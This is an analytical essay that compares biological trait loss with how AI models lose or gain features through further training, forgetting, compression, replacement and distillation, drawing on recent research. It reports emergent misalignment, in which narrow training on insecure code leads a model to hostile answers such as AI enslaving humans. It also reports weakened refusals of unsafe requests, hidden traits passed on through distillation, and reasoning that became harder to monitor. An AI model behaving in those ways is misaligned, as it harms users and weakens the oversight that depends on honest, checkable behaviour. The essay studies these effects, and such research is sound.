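Developers already shrink, retrain and replace AI models, and researchers have measured some of what is lost. Biological mechanisms such as decay, selection against cost and pleiotropy are each relevant to these losses only if AI development has something that works like them. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) applies the same standard to a different prediction, that AI abilities will jump suddenly because human abilities did. He argues that nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and that human progress sped up once culture let people pass on some of what they learned. AI development has no such bottleneck, so he thinks the human case provides no evidence about AI.

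### Exact copying and forgetting

A language model's abilities depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers in a file. Computers copy files exactly and can check each copy against the original. A cavefish's unused genes pick up mutations over the generations, but a stored model can still write a poem even if nobody has asked it for one in ten years. With almost no copying errors, neutral loss would take practically forever.

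Bostrom argues that error-correcting codes could make errors negligible when uploaded minds are copied, and that encryption could ensure that a random change almost always destroys a copy instead of altering it. But he doubts that this would stop new variants from arising, because agents change as they learn, and modules from different minds may behave unexpectedly when combined. Preventing all such changes might require banning experimentation and self-improvement, a ban he considers undesirable in itself.

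Forgetting is the closest thing to decay in current AI. After a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions, to reason or to work in a field such as law. This changes weights that older abilities depend on, and nothing maintains those abilities unless the new material also exercises them, which resembles relaxed selection. But training changes the weights to improve performance on the new material, not at random, so some of the damage is closer to pleiotropy than to decay.

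Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, followed individual test questions through almost 30 combinations of model and further training. Average scores can hide losses. If a score falls by 10 points, the model may have lost 10% of the answers, or it may have lost 25% and gained 15%. The researchers therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards. They then subtracted the share expected from lucky guesses, which for questions with k options is

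(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b),

where a and b are the accuracies before and after. With four options and accuracies of 80% and 70%, that is 2% of the questions.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate. Some of the larger losses were in knowledge and culture, while maths and logic often improved. These figures may overstate what the models lost, because a model can fail to produce an answer it still has. Some models specialised for coding added computer code after their answers, which made the answers hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced this problem.

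Further training can change a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion weights on legal or medical material and tested them before and after. After legal training, one of the largest scored 0.4% higher on a test of general knowledge but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. Training on example answers did the most damage, lowering scores by 12.7% on average under matched conditions, compared with 2.7% for training on which of two answers people prefer. It also made Google's Gemma models 39% less wordy and 55% less likely to attempt vaguely specified tasks. This took one pass through 60,000 examples, and nobody had been trying to remove anything. Preference training afterwards restored some of the lost behaviour.

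Early neural networks often lost old skills abruptly. According to *Thomson* (2026), today's large models usually lose particular abilities slowly, which is harder to notice. *Made in Hungary* (2026) compared three models adapted to Hungarian with the models they came from and found that the adapted models did worse on almost every benchmark.

Developers can prevent much of this loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a model forgets far less if its new training also includes text similar to its original training text. The model can generate this text itself. In effect, including it maintains the selection that preserved the old abilities. This works only if the model has enough capacity for both the old and new abilities. Most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

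A feature can also vanish when developers replace a model. Pope notes that developers train each new model from scratch, so it inherits designs and data but not weights. A habit that arose by chance in the old model and that nobody tests for may not arise in the new one.

### What compression removes

Developers have strong reasons to make models cheaper to run. In November 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling five- to tenfold a year. They attributed roughly a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms and the rest to hardware and competition. This is good evidence of pressure to cut costs, but it doesn't show that anyone cut them by removing something people value.

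A standard model uses about the same amount of computing to produce a word whatever facts or preferences its weights contain, so deleting one preference saves no computing. Behaviour that adds words, such as joking before answering or working through a problem step by step, uses more computing each time. Cells have a similar asymmetry, since storing a gene takes far less energy than expressing it. Because written reasoning adds words, it is an obvious target for saving computing. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but no one has shown that pressure for efficiency was the cause.

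Developers also compress the whole model to reduce the memory and computation it needs. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits. Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven such techniques on more than 40 datasets. The table gives some of its results for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages of the uncompressed model's score.

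| Compression | Knowledge | Other languages and social bias | Multi-step reasoning | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 84% | 68% | 40% | 73% | 101% |
| 4-bit weights (AWQ) | 100% | 96% | 87% | 100% | 98% |
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 100% | 90% | 81% | 89% | 84% |
| Distilled at half the size (Minitron-Width) | 95% | 65% | 61% | 45% | 84% |

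Of the four kinds of ability in the table, knowledge usually held up best. Across 17 combinations of model and technique, how much ability a model kept had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how much of its safety behaviour it kept. Seventeen combinations are too few to rule out a modest link, but a developer who tests only ability could miss a loss of safety.

von Rad and colleagues suggest that knowledge survives because researchers have long judged compression methods by multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and have in effect optimised the methods for them. One of their experiments supports this. Pruning methods use a sample of text to decide which weights matter. When the researchers replaced the usual web text with reasoning problems, a pruned Llama model's accuracy on school maths rose from 37% to 55%, and its knowledge scores held up. (The unpruned model scored 77%.) So part of the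 loss depended on what the developers had chosen to measure. The same change didn't help quantized models.

The format of the tests also explains some of the pattern. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from a list. After they pruned half the weights, the model could still choose the right answer but no longer produce it in its own words for 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones. In these cases, the first piece of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's options for what to write next.

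Wen and colleagues found that pruning cut the model's accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when they took only its top choice at each step. When they let it answer each question ten times and counted the question as correct if any answer was right, accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Much of the knowledge was still there, like a gene that is intact but switched off. Smaller models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer as well.

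None of this settles whether compression removes abilities because nobody measured them or because they were fragile to begin with. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, separated the two by also damaging models at random. They applied four kinds of random damage and three real compression methods to eight models, and tested 16 tasks in four answer formats. The share of an ability that survived was roughly

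e^(−n × h),

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of that task in that format. Under compression, n was typically 1.4 times as high for writing a short answer as for choosing one, and 6.5 times as high for writing it twice in a fixed template. Damage that leaves 80% of the ability to choose an answer would therefore leave about 73% of the ability to write it, but only 23% of the ability to write it in the template.

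Random damage and deliberate compression removed abilities in nearly the same order (a median correlation of 0.875 within a model). Models first lost the abilities in which the intact model only narrowly favoured the right answer. They also lost rare facts before common ones. When Wang and Bagci tested capital cities, the country-capital pairs that appear together most often in a large collection of training text lasted longest. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) lists earlier studies that found disproportionate losses on rare examples, long documents and languages with fewer resources.

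For short answers, then, selection isn't needed to explain most of the order of loss. As with the ribose deletions in *E. coli*, the same loss in many separate lineages is weak evidence that the loss was an advantage. But Wang and Bagci's order did not hold reliably for longer tasks, and pruning made multi-step reasoning more fragile. Changing the sample text also made a large difference on these tasks, so what developers measure may matter most there.

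The traits that Bostrom worries about are further from what standard benchmarks measure. *ACE-Compression* (2026) comes closest to testing them. It found that compressed models keep broad knowledge and basic instruction-following better than they keep a stable persona or a grasp of what people are thinking. Their overall scores can remain acceptable even after the last two have weakened.

Compression can also go from nearly harmless to ruinous in one step. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) measured how much worse models became at predicting text. Storing the weights in four bits raised the error by a few tenths of a nat in large models and by one to two nats in small ones. (An increase of one nat means that a model gives the correct next piece of text, on average, about 37% of the probability it gave before.) Storing them in three bits raised the error by 4.6 to 28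 nats in 12 of 14 models, which made those models useless. A developer would notice that at once and go back to four bits, so gradual losses are more likely to reach users.

### Side effects of training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to code, about a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. Researchers call this effect of the training emergent misalignment.

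Training an AI model on narrow material can change its behavior broadly, which closely resembles pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that this occurs across model families and sizes, even when researchers restrict the training to a very small change in the weights. The side effects depend on the training material. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommend harmful things. Researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects.

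Evidence from inside the models suggests that the behaviours share mechanisms. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. It ranked the heads in several separately trained models by their link to misaligned answers, and three of the top five locations were the same in every model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training shifts a model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. These findings are correlations, but earlier researchers changed models' behaviour by altering their activity along the directions associated with misalignment, which is closer to a test of cause.

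Most of this work is about traits that models gain, but models can also lose traits. For example, training a model for another purpose can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, preference training on legal material reduced Llama models' refusals of unsafe requests by 7%.

Distillation can pass on a trait that does not appear in the training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal. A feature could therefore persist from one model to the next without anyone selecting it, much as a neutral mutation spreads by hitchhiking.

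This route looks unreliable, though. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. The effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, a student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, and in 13% without them. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these results may not explain the effect that Cloud's team found in OpenAI's models.

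### Features that cost little

Programs tend to accumulate useless code when there is no penalty for it. Genetic programming, for example, breeds new programs by swapping pieces between the best old ones, and much of the code these programs gain does nothing, such as adding zero to a number. They grow partly because far more long programs than short ones produce a given behaviour, so changes that don't affect a program's score tend to make it longer.

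Padding can also be an advantage. If a swap replaces a useless stretch of code, the offspring works as well as its parent, so padded programs more often have undamaged offspring. Spare DNA had the opposite effect in the simulated bacteria of Aevol, probably because longer genomes in Aevol undergo more mutations, whereas a typical genetic programming system makes one swap per offspring, however long the program is.

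Programmers can stop the growth by charging for length. If they subtract c points from a program's score for each instruction, the Price equation gives the charge at which selection neither lengthens nor shortens the programs:

c = Cov(length, score)/Var(length).

Here Cov is the covariance between program length and score before the penalty, and Var is the variance in length. If the covariance is 8 and the variance is 400, the penalty is 8/400 = 0.02 points per instruction. A higher penalty makes the programs shrink, as they did in Tierra when long programs took longer to copy. The calculation assumes that swapping pieces doesn't itself change the average length.

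Ordinary software also accumulates unused code, which stays until someone decides to remove it. Nothing was removing it at Meta, so the company built SCARF, a system its engineers described in 2023. SCARF finds and deletes unused code and data, often without human help, and in one year it deleted more than 104 million lines of code. Meta did this mainly because unused code gets in the way of the engineers who maintain the rest and old data can compromise users' privacy, rather than to save computing resources.

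### Deletion, protection and restoration

A designer can remove a feature and rebuild whatever depended on it in the same version. Evolution can only make such a change through intermediate forms that all survive and reproduce, which may be why nearly every mammal still has seven neck vertebrae. Pleiotropy, where one gene or component affects several traits, therefore protects a feature less well in AI than in animals, at least where developers understand how the parts are connected. In neural networks they often don't. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

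Designers can also keep a feature at a loss, or bring it back. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that they missed the older model's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI did not have to develop the model again, so Dollo's law has no counterpart here. OpenAI then withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Saved weights make it possible to run a model, but somebody still has to be willing to pay for it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, though the promise does not cover running them.

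Restoring a single feature is harder than restoring a whole model. Developers can average the weights of an old and a new version, but Thede and colleagues found that mixing in more of the old model removed more of the new training's benefit. Harmon and colleagues found that merging models does not reliably undo forgetting. A company that wants an old model's manner and a new model's ability may have to train for both.

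Bostrom suggests that before an upload changes itself, it could make a copy with authority to reverse the change if it turned out badly. This safeguard deals with accidents, but it would not help if the change removed a feature and the copy approved of the loss.

*Losing the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that consciousness is probably unnecessary for efficient thought. The chess computer Deep Blue played well without feeling pleasure or pain, and engineers have repeatedly reproduced what minds do without copying how minds do it. A superintelligent AI that started out conscious might therefore remove its consciousness if being conscious served none of its goals and it did not value consciousness for its own sake. It could do this in a single decision and without any rivals, whereas selection would take many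 generations.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this a guess, and they allow that some deep kind of reflection may be most efficient when it is conscious. Deep Blue is weak evidence against that, because it shows only that a machine can play chess without consciousness. To remove consciousness, an AI would also have to identify which of its processes produced it, and those processes might do other work the AI needed. It would also need a reason to remove it. If consciousness used almost no extra computing, removing it would save almost none, and an AI that was indifferent to it might leave it alone. Nobody knows how many resources consciousness would use in an AI, or whether any existing system is conscious.
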